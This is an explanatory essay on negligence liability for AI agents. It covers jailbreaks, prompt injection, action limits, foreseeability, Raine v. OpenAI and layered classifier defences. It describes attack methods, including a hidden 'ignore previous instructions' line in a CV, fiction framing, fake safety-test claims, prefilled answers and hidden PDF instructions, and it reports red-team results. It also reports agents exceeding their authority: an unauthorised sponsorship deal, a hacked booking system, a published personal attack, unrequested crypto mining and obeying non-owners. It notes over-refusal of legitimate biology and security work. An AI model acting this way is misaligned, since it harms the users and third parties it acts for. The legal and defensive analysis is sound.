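# How Jailbreak Safeguards and Action Limits Affect Liability for AI Agents

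## AI agents, jailbreaks and the law of negligence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that act on the world, such as email, payments or code. Companies now use agents to write software, answer customers and send messages for people, often with nobody watching each step. When an agent harms someone in the United States, the main law that applies is negligence, which requires people and companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a reasonable person or company would take in the circumstances. A company accused of negligence will usually point first to its safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm or to limit the harm.

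### From instruction to action

A language model by itself only produces text. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus software that gives the model tools. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the EU's AI Act deliberately leaves "agent" undefined because it regulates AI systems in general, and an agent already meets every part of its definition of an AI system.

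*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight for a conference next week. The model breaks the task into searching several airlines, comparing prices and paying. It then writes a request for the first search in a format that the surrounding software recognises. Such a request is called a tool call, and it is how the model's text leads to an action. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its next request. A NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (2025) describes this loop of output, action and new input as the basis of agents built on language models. The loop continues until the model writes a request to pay with the user's card and the software submits it.

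When a chatbot drafts an email, the user reads the draft and decides whether to send it, so a person checks the model's output before it has any effect. In the flight example, nobody checks anything between the instruction and the purchase.

Suppose a travel agency offers this flight-booking agent on its website. The developer is the company that trained the model or built the agent product around it. The travel agency is the deployer, the business that puts the agent to work and gives it tools and permissions. The traveller is the user. One company can fill more than one role, and real supply chains are often longer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) also includes the cloud provider that hosts the model among those who might share responsibility.

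### Three sources of harm

A jailbreak is an attack in which a model's own user enters input that gets the model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the examples of presenting a harmful request as fiction and claiming to be running an authorised safety test. At the travel agency, a customer could pose as an employee testing the refund system to get the agent to refund somebody else's ticket.

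With prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider who may never touch the system at all. A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as a web page or email, which it then follows as if its user had given them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The trick can work because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text in front of it, whoever wrote that text. For this reason David C thinks it very possible that developers will never fully eliminate the problem. (Security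 researchers often call the CV trick "indirect" prompt injection, since some of them also use "prompt injection" for things a user types.)

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported, in a story Yao retells, that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which Heyneman had never authorised. He could not pay for it, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

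Sometimes an agent harms someone other than its user. Axios gives the example of an Australian man who wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full. His agent allegedly got him one by breaking into the studio's booking software and displacing somebody who had already booked.

The source of the harm affects liability because it determines who else can be blamed. A jailbreak involves a user who set out to misuse the system, while a prompt injection involves an outsider who did so, though the victim may have no way to find that person. In a case like the fitness class, the only people and companies to blame are those that built the agent or put it to work.

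### What a model will agree to do and what an agent can do

Some safeguards affect whether a model will comply with a request. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, give them standing instructions, and watch for users trying to get round both. Ramakrishnan calls the measures available to developers who keep control of their models "decidedly imperfect" but says they still offer substantial protection. He cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported in December 2025 that, for some kinds of malicious request, jailbreaking the best-protected models was taking longer and requiring more sophisticated attacks. The institute had still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

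An action guardrail limits what an agent can do, whatever the model has been persuaded to attempt. Suppose the travel agency's payment software rejects any charge above $600. If a customer jailbreaks the model into ordering a first-class ticket that exceeds the limit, the payment will fail. The limit also holds if the model follows an instruction planted on an airline's web page or simply makes a mistake, because the payment software does not depend on the model's judgement. A confirmation gate, which makes the agent stop and get a person's approval before acting, can serve the same purpose. David C recommends that designers concentrate on such constraints rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from the model. Without them, an attacker who controls the model can do whatever its tools allow.

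However, guardrails have to fit the harm. A spending cap would probably not have helped Heyneman, because his agent got him into trouble by agreeing to a deal, before any money moved. Requiring a person to approve any commitment to a third party would have caught the deal.

### The elements of negligence

Ramakrishnan argues that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The details vary by state. California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (Judicial Council of California, 2024), requires the plaintiff to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Lawyers usually divide the claim into four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The plaintiff must show that each element is more likely than not.

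Duty is normally easy to establish, because modern courts recognise a broad obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that defendants in most cases do not contest it. They have stronger grounds to contest it when a third party did the harm, because courts often find no duty to prevent other people's wrongdoing unless the defendant made the danger worse.

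Safeguards matter most to the element of breach, which is a failure to take reasonable care. The standard is objective, so a developer is not excused for never having heard of a commonly used precaution. Following industry practice is not a defense if the whole industry is careless. But Choi writes that the law would not require a developer to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. A jury usually decides after the event whether the care was good enough, and courts have a cost-benefit test to help assess it.

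Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the link between them is not too remote or unforeseeable. Even if the defendant was careless and its agent did the damage, the plaintiff must show that the carelessness itself made the difference. If a developer skipped a round of safety tests, for example, the plaintiff must show that the tests would have changed something, perhaps by leading the developer to add a safeguard or hold the model back.

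Damage means an injury of a kind the law compensates, such as bodily harm or damage to property. Pure economic loss, meaning money lost without either of these, often does not qualify, which is a problem because many agents only handle money and make deals. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a sales agent that malfunctions because of its developer's negligence and defrauds a consumer. Under established doctrine, the consumer's negligence claim fails because the developer owed the consumer no duty of care. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should change this. Choi notes that a minority of courts already allow some claims for economic loss. Until more do, someone in Heyneman's position may have to rely on contract or consumer law instead.

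Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, while negligence depends on the defendant's conduct. Some product liability rules are strict, meaning that a seller is liable no matter how careful it was. But the test for a design defect is close to negligence in practice. A design is defective if it is unreasonably unsafe, which plaintiffs often show by pointing to a feasible safer design. Courts have not settled whether AI software counts as a product.

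### How safeguards reduce liability

A California statute, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence, and Choi considers that defence weak under ordinary negligence law too. In practice, Ramakrishnan found that developers answering complaints about dangerous model behaviour all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and found no case in which a developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, for example, a suit over a user's suicide, OpenAI answered that it "took reasonable steps, including building safety guardrails into its models".

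Safeguards can be evidence of reasonable care, but they don't give a company immunity. A jury can look at a long list of them and still conclude that a reasonable company would have done more. But safeguards can reduce liability in five ways.

Safeguards and action limits reduce liability most obviously by preventing harm. If software blocks a harmful payment, for example, that payment causes no loss to sue over. Negligence law compensates injuries, so even a reckless company owes nothing in negligence if its agent hurts nobody. Similarly, a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone may get a ticket but won't owe damages.

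Precautions also make breach harder to prove if harm does occur. They therefore lower both the chance of an injury and the chance that a court will blame the company for one, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, a burden that some scholars want strict liability to remove. Meeting a recognised safety standard helps the defendant, though Choi describes it as persuasive evidence of reasonable care, not automatic proof.

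Safeguards also support arguments about causation and shared fault. A company can argue that the extra measure the plaintiff wanted would not have prevented the injury, or that someone else shares the blame, such as a user who worked for hours to defeat the safeguards or a deployer who switched off an approval step that the developer had supplied. Yao notes that tort law has long had ways of dividing liability among several wrongdoers, including comparative fault, which assigns each party a share of the blame. But courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable danger, in which case the attacker's involvement does not by itself relieve the company of liability. Judges also tend to be more lenient about proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, according to Ramakrishnan, so poor safeguards may also weaken a company's causation defence.

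Safeguards also make punitive damages less likely. Courts award these on top of compensation to punish outrageous conduct, which includes reckless indifference to the rights of others. Serious safeguards are good evidence that a company was not indifferent. But a company's records can also support punitive damages. If a test report revealed a danger and the company made no attempt to fix it, the report shows that the company knew. Ramakrishnan worries that this prospect discourages developers from investigating risks.

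Finally, safeguards may make insurance or a statutory defence available. An insurer will want to know how well a company controls its agents before covering them, although the company remains just as liable when the insurer pays. A legislature can also protect companies that comply with its safety rules from suit. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that without such protection, courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability.

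## Which harms a company must guard against, including deliberate misuse

A company is negligent only if it fails to guard against a harm that a reasonable company would have anticipated. Lawyers call this requirement foreseeability. So the first step in building safeguards is to list the harms an agent could foreseeably cause and work out who can best prevent each one.

An office agent might read a small firm's email, pay its invoices and update its customer records. It could pay a fake invoice, send one client's file to another client, or delete records that nobody had backed up. The developer can train the model to respond cautiously to odd requests. The firm, as deployer, can decide which accounts the agent may pay and whether it needs access to payments at all. The employee who gives it tasks can check what it is about to send.

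A company takes a risk if it assumes that somebody else will deal with a harm. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, points out that plaintiffs can sue everyone in the supply chain and then use discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, to find out who controlled the risk. They may allege that a company should have anticipated misuse, tested the system for the particular job, trained the people using it, or picked a more suitable tool. The court then decides whether any of these duties exists.

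### Where foreseeability enters a case

American courts consider foreseeability under duty, breach and proximate cause, and they ask a slightly different question under each. Abungu (2026) covers all three in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*.

A judge decides whether a company owed a duty, and states differ in how judges make that decision. Oregon's courts effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but will drop the presumption for strong policy reasons. New York's courts look closely at the facts, including the relationship between the parties and the kind of harm. These differences matter because a plaintiff who loses on duty never reaches a jury.

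To decide breach, juries consider how likely an injury was, how bad it could have been and what the defendant could have done about it, given what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. The exact injury need not have been predictable. Abungu uses an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they took the same risk.

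Proximate cause is the part of causation that keeps liability from extending to every remote consequence of a careless act. The jury asks whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk the defendant foreseeably created. A plaintiff can lose because the type of injury was unexpected, the chain of events was freakish, or nobody would have thought this particular person was in danger.

Judges have long disagreed about whether duty or proximate cause should limit liability for unforeseeable harm. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railroad guard accidentally caused a passenger's package to fall. It contained fireworks, which exploded and injured a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railroad owed her no duty, since nobody could have foreseen a danger to her. The dissenting judge thought the railroad owed a duty to everyone, and would have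 treated the unusual nature of the accident as a question of proximate cause.

### How to describe the harm

Whether a harm was foreseeable often depends on how generally the court describes it. Suppose a fraudster sends the office agent a PDF with hidden instructions, and a payment meant for a supplier goes to the fraudster instead. (This example leaves aside the rule against claims for pure economic loss.) The plaintiff's lawyer will say that an agent with access to payments misused its access. The developer's lawyer will say that white text on page nine of a PDF led the agent to merge two supplier records, after which a scheduled payment used the wrong bank details. Both descriptions are accurate. Almost anyone could have foreseen the harm as the plaintiff's lawyer describes it, but nobody could have foreseen the specific sequence of events that the developer's lawyer describes.

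Abungu illustrates this with a hospital agent that schedules operations. The agent wrongly pushes a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that the mistake came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, which no reasonable developer could have anticipated. In a state like New York, a judge might accept this argument and end the case before trial. If the judge instead asks whether a malfunctioning agent could injure a patient, the answer is obviously yes.

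Several scholars, including two whom Abungu discusses, want courts to prefer the general description. Gabriel Weil accepts that complicated alignment failures and malicious misuse make foreseeability uncertain. For proximate cause in particular, he suggests holding a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. Maarten Herbosch argues that a court can still find negligence if a reasonable developer or user would have foreseen the category of harm. He thinks tort law needs targeted refinements to cope with AI, not an overhaul.

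Och expects plaintiffs to do the same in practice, by pointing to risks the industry already discusses widely, such as hallucinations, misuse and people relying too heavily on AI output.

If "the agent might do something harmful" were specific enough, every harm would be foreseeable and the requirement would be pointless. A sensible test is whether the description would have helped the company choose a precaution. "The agent may pay a fraudster" passes because the company could respond by checking new bank details and capping payments. "The agent may cause harm" is too vague to help, while a description that specifies page nine of the PDF is so narrow that it would only help the company guard against that page.

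### Abungu's argument from design choices

Developers can argue that if the people who built a model cannot predict what it will do, a reasonable person could not be expected to either. Abungu answers that the developers chose to build a model they could not predict.

Abungu's argument begins with abstraction, the engineer's habit of defining a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, thinks about water and beans going in and coffee coming out, but not about where the beans come from. Abungu thinks AI developers have ignored predictability in much the same way. They use transformers, the very large neural networks behind today's language models, because these perform better than simpler models whose reasoning a person could follow, such as decision trees. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the developer specifies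 a reward and the model learns its own way to earn it. These choices leave developers unable to say how the model will handle every situation. Because they accepted that unpredictability in return for performance, Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let them use it as an excuse.

In response to the objection that complex systems are opaque by nature, Abungu argues that developers could still reduce the opacity, and that ignoring a known risk is a choice. Another objection is that AI companies spend heavily on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. Abungu regards this spending as an attempt to repair a problem the companies created by putting performance first. A third objection is that the whole industry builds models this way, but courts have often held that an entire industry's custom can be careless.

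The argument has a practical weakness, because nobody can build a useful office agent out of decision trees, so developers could only choose whether to build such an agent at all. Abungu nearly concedes this, writing that the design choices are "the reason the technology functions as it does". That is a decent reason to make developers pay for the harm their agents cause, however careful they were, but a weaker reason to call any particular developer careless.

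However, Abungu's proposal doesn't need the stronger conclusion, because it mostly concerns duty. Courts that already presume a duty would continue to do so, and would let policy reasons defeat the presumption only in extraordinary cases, such as a threat to national security. Courts that now examine the facts closely at the duty stage would switch to a general rule that a developer should foresee any personal injury resulting from its agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction. (Misalignment means that the agent pursues something its developer or user did not want.) Juries would still consider the detailed facts when deciding breach and proximate cause, so a developer could win by showing that it took reasonable care.

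The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating have objected to removing foreseeability from the test for duty, arguing that nobody can take precautions against a harm they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that juries would still consider foreseeability later in the case, and that compensating injured people matters as well as encouraging precautions. The proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers, so it would help the heart patient's family but not a firm whose agent paid a fraudster.

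### What published incidents add

Harms become more foreseeable as people report them. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that deployers now know, or ought to know, about the harm agents can do by exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions, because enough such cases have been published. They consider an agent's unpredictability part of the foreseeable risk. They rely largely on Australian and English cases, but also cite the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law.

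Heyneman's Davos sponsorship is one such incident. Once it became public, a company that let its agent negotiate with strangers could hardly claim that an expensive commitment was unforeseeable. Yao describes another, from February 2026, in which a coding agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on a software maintainer after its code was rejected. The agent's operator had given it broad freedom to find bugs, reply to people and blog, and had not read the post before it was published. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, mentions an Alibaba agent that started mining cryptocurrency during training without being asked.

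A company's decisions should be judged only in light of incidents it could have known about when it made them. But a deployer that keeps an agent running for a year has many chances to reconsider its decisions, and Och warns that a harm courts consider unforeseeable one year may be foreseeable the next. So the list of harms a company must guard against needs regular updates.

Blycha and colleagues believe that people inside most organisations now use agents without approval, and that directors ought to know this. If they are right, a firm may be liable for harm caused by an agent it didn't know it had. They rely mainly on company law, much of it Australian, so an American court deciding a negligence case might not agree.

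### When somebody misuses an agent on purpose

Liability is harder to decide when someone deliberately misuses an agent, because the company can blame the person who wanted to do harm. Courts have traditionally asked whether that person's act was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves the earlier, careless party of liability.

Under section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's misconduct or makes that misconduct possible. Under section 34, when an independent act also helped cause the harm, the careless party is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct careless.

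Suppose the firm lets its office agent send customer records to anyone who claims to be a colleague. A violent man poses as one, gets his former wife's new address and attacks her. His crime does not excuse the firm, because keeping addresses away from dangerous people is a large part of why firms should check who is asking. But if he hits a cyclist while driving to her house, the cyclist has no good claim against the firm, because preventing traffic accidents is not a reason for protecting customer records.

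The Restatement is not a statute, and state courts can depart from it. Och expects some courts to treat misuse of AI as breaking the chain of causation and others to treat it as foreseeable, especially if the warnings or safeguards were poor. (The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive is firmer, and keeps the maker of a defective product fully liable to the victim even if a third party contributed to the damage.)

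### The jailbreak defence

A developer may argue that the user's jailbreak was the superseding cause of the harm. Krook, who writes about crimes committed through AI agents, says the developer would have to prove who the user was, that this user jailbroke the model, and possibly that the safeguards against jailbreaking were sufficient. Krook thinks it would be unconscionable for a developer to build weak safeguards and then blame the person who got past them, and would allow the defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks. Krook discusses mostly UK law and cites no case that lays down these requirements, so they are better read as a prediction than as a settled test.

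All of them could be difficult to meet. A user can hide behind a VPN, or run a downloadable model that requires no account. Without a record of the conversation, nobody can tell whether the user tricked the agent, asked openly for something harmful and got it, or asked for something innocent that went wrong. What counts as sophisticated also changes over time. Asking a model to play a bank robber in a story is an old trick, and a developer whose agent still fell for it would get little sympathy. The research group FAR.AI found a less obvious method, in which the user writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues from there. But developers could prepare for this method once FAR.AI had published it.

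A developer would find it very hard to argue that jailbreaking in general is unforeseeable. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had jailbroken its model Claude and used it to attack about thirty targets, succeeding in a few cases. Developers also test their own models for this weakness, and Krook notes that the results could show that a developer knew which crimes its model might assist. A developer that blames a jailbreak will therefore usually be arguing mostly that it took reasonable care, and the dispute will be about whether its safeguards were good enough for a well-known threat.

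### Misuse in *Raine v. OpenAI*

The best-known attempt at such a defence is OpenAI's in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case about a chatbot. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed it with ChatGPT for months. Their claims include negligence and strict product liability.

OpenAI replied in November that the harm resulted from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). It cited terms of use that forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to bypass its protections or use it for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times (Silberling, 2025, *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before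 suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*). OpenAI filed the chat logs under seal, so outsiders cannot check how Adam got past the protections.

In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". The complaint alleges that OpenAI could have identified and stopped dangerous conversations, or flagged them for human review, but did not.

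The terms of use may help OpenAI argue that Adam was partly at fault, but they weaken any claim that his use was "unforeseeable", because a company that forbids people to use its product for self-harm has plainly thought of the possibility. The alleged misuser was also the victim, so if a jury found Adam partly at fault, California's comparative fault rule would normally reduce the damages but not eliminate them. A stranger injured by somebody else's jailbreak would have no such fault to count against them.

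At the end of January 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen M. Murphy coordinated the case with other suits against OpenAI, 13 in all, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco in December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* courtroom report.

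A separate federal suit has already raised the problem of how to describe the harm. OpenAI asked the court to wait for the state cases, but Judge Seeborg refused. Daily Journal reported that one reason was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the defendant knew about, and OpenAI may have known different things about self-harm than about harm to others.

### What AB 316 rules out

In all such cases, California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The firm with the office agent cannot escape liability just by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

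Under AB 316, a defendant can still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can still argue that somebody else, such as the user or the deployer, was at fault. A developer may also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which is nearly the same as the forbidden defence that the agent acted on its own. If courts accept this argument freely, AB 316 will not achieve much. Abungu's point about design choices gives them a reason to be sceptical of it.

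### Dividing the harms between developer, deployer and user

A court that finds a harm was foreseeable still has to decide who should have prevented it. Yao makes this point against scholars who rely on general foreseeability, and suggests borrowing rules from the law on people who work for others.

Someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for how the contractor does the job. Yao would treat a user who sets an agent a goal similarly, unless the user controlled or approved the method. Heyneman's request for meetings in Davos shouldn't authorise a five-figure sponsorship. The blame would fall on whichever company let the agent agree to terms without a spending cap or an approval step, though a user who knowingly gave an agent blanket authority might share it. If the agent dropped the user's goal and pursued another, Yao would free the user of all liability and hold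 the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

This is a proposal, and the comparison with contractors is imperfect. A victim can sue a careless contractor but cannot sue an AI agent, so if the user is excused, the developer and the deployer can still dispute which of them is liable. The best way to decide is probably to look at what each one controls. The developer controls how the model responds to attacks, while the deployer controls which tools and records the model can access.

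Users have responsibilities too. Krook suggests that someone who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write and send one, and so might be responsible if the email is defamatory. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Yao discusses, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. The court blamed the lawyers for failing to check the citations.

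For the office agent, a first list of harms might look like this. More than one party may be liable for any of them.

| Harm | Source | Best placed to prevent it | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes and sends scam emails | An employee jailbreaks the model | Developer | Were the safeguards good enough for the developer to blame the employee? |
| The agent forwards client files to an outsider | Instructions hidden in an email | Deployer, by limiting what the agent can read and send | Should the deployer or the developer have stopped a known kind of attack? |
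| The agent gives a customer's address to an attacker | An impostor poses as a colleague | Deployer, by checking who is asking | Was the attack among the risks that made the disclosure careless? |
| The agent agrees to an expensive contract | The agent's own mistake | Deployer, by requiring approval | Did the user give it that authority? |
| The agent puts invented facts in a letter to a client | The agent's own mistake | User, by checking the letter | Did the developer warn users clearly enough? |

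## Building safeguards against jailbreaks and prompt injection

Large developers put several safeguards between a user and a harmful result, because each safeguard misses some attacks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compare this in *Constitutional Classifiers* to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes but few holes go all the way through the stack. A plaintiff suing over a jailbreak can ask about each safeguard separately, including why the company didn't make it stronger.

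Suppose an employee tries to get the office agent to write scam emails. Before the agent writes anything, the developer can check the account and screen the request. The model may then refuse. If it doesn't, another check can cut off the reply, and monitoring may later reveal a pattern in the employee's requests.

### Account checks and access tiers

A developer can decide how much help to offer based on who holds the account, before anyone types a request. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work must apply through a verification programme. OpenAI is stricter with accounts it has assessed as higher risk, and it trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for those users.

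These checks need very little computing power and don't slow a conversation down, but they burden people who have good reasons for asking but cannot easily prove it, such as a security researcher with no employer to vouch for them.

An account check fails when an approved user turns out to be malicious, or when a criminal gets into an approved account. The failure can be hard to spot because the developer has allowed the account's activity. It can also be more serious than a failure on an ordinary account, since approved accounts have fewer other safeguards.

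Agents add another difficulty because they may take instructions from people who never log in. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of six agents with email, chat, file storage and the power to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners or disclosed sensitive information, and impostors could pose as an owner. The agents resisted some other attacks, such as requests to help forge emails. The researchers had put no restrictions on the agents' tools, so a careful deployer should see less damage. But the office firm would still need a way to check whether a message from the boss is genuine.

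### Classifiers on the input

A classifier is a model that only sorts text into categories, in this case allowed and forbidden. An input classifier checks a request before the main model answers it. Because the two are separate, an attacker who can jailbreak the main model still has to get past the classifier.

The check uses extra computing on every request and can delay the start of the reply. The classifier also blocks some harmless requests, and these false positives have been a particular problem for biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, but continued to block work that could be used for good or harm in fields such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests that the original settings blocked a lot of legitimate research.

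A developer can make false positives less harmful by offering something short of a refusal. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that requests flagged by Fable 5's classifiers go to a weaker model. A biologist whose legitimate request is flagged then still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

Developers hear about false positives quickly because users complain. Missed attacks are harder to notice, since nobody complains and they look like any other allowed request in the logs.

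### Refusal training and the ranking of instructions

Developers train models on examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer. They also train models to rank instructions by who gave them. Typically the developer's rules come first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. Text that arrives through a tool, such as a web page or an email, should have no authority. If the office firm has told its agent never to send out client lists, neither an employee's request nor a line in a stranger's email should override that.

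But the model has only learned a tendency to follow the ranking, and nothing in the software enforces it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a way to strengthen this tendency. OpenAI trained one model to attack its others, then used the weaknesses it found to make them more robust. The company automated the attacks because existing methods of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) could not keep pace with its models. Those models had also reached the top of common robustness tests.

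Refusal training adds no delay once a model is in use. Its main drawback is that the model may also refuse harmless requests. In cybersecurity tests of its coding agent, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but wrongly refused legitimate ones more often.

Deployers also affect this layer through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 found that safety instructions in its website's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. A business that connects Opus 5 to its own software without such instructions gets weaker protection than a visitor to Anthropic's website. If the agent then does harm, the plaintiff's lawyer will probably ask why the business left the instructions out.

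Refusals can also weaken between versions of a model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity group's tests of OpenAI's newest flagship before its release in November. OpenAI supplied the same model with different safeguards switched on. With the biology classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, although earlier models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused in similar tests. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

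The versions with all their safeguards on refused all of those requests throughout, even while the model's own refusals were failing. This supports using layers of safeguards. It also means SecureBio would have missed the weak layer if it had tested only the finished product.

### Classifiers on the output

An output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it. Users see the words as they appear, so the classifier has to judge each new piece of text without knowing how the reply will end. If the text becomes harmful, the system cuts off the rest, but it can't take back words already on the screen. An agent's output includes its tool calls, so in principle the same kind of check could stop a harmful call before it runs.

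Anthropic's classifiers are the best-documented of this kind. Sharma and colleagues first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. In the version for chemical weapons, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone purify restricted chemicals. A language model used the list to write example requests and replies. The team translated and rephrased these, added known jailbreaks, and used the results to train an input classifier and an output classifier. To cover a new danger, the team could edit the list and generate new examples.

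The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a dangerous field. The testers had to extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team estimates that the testers spent about 4,700 hours on this, with a low estimate of 3,000. Some testers extracted harmful information, but none got all ten answers with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

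However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The team trained improved classifiers and tested them automatically on jailbreaks kept out of the training data. With these classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% without them. On real traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. Because the hours of human testing were done on the prototype and these modest increases in refusals and computing were measured on the later version, a company that quoted them together would make its product sound better tested than it was.

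A bug made it look as though one tester had beaten the prototype. The surrounding software kept sending text, up to 128 tokens, after the classifier had flagged the reply. A developer with an excellent classifier could still lose a negligence case over a bug like that.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

A year later, Anthropic published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports new weaknesses in the older design, which judged the model's output separately from the request. A reply that looks innocent by itself may be harmful as the answer to a particular question, so the new "exchange classifier" judges the reply together with the request.

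This worked better but used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce that, the team added a first stage that needs little compute, screens every exchange, and passes only suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. As a model processes text, it produces many numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This takes almost no extra computation because the main model has already calculated the activations. The system averages the probe's score over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. If the average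 passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and Haiku at 0.45.

Testers again tried to extract answers to questions about weapons, this time eight of them. The team counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

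| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to discover. It did not get all eight questions answered at the required level of detail.

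The fall in cost is impressive, but the evidence of robustness is weaker than the table suggests. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced only three or four high-risk jailbreaks, so finding only one could partly be luck. The systems also protected different models, and the team changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. Attackers who adapt to a published defence often defeat it. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

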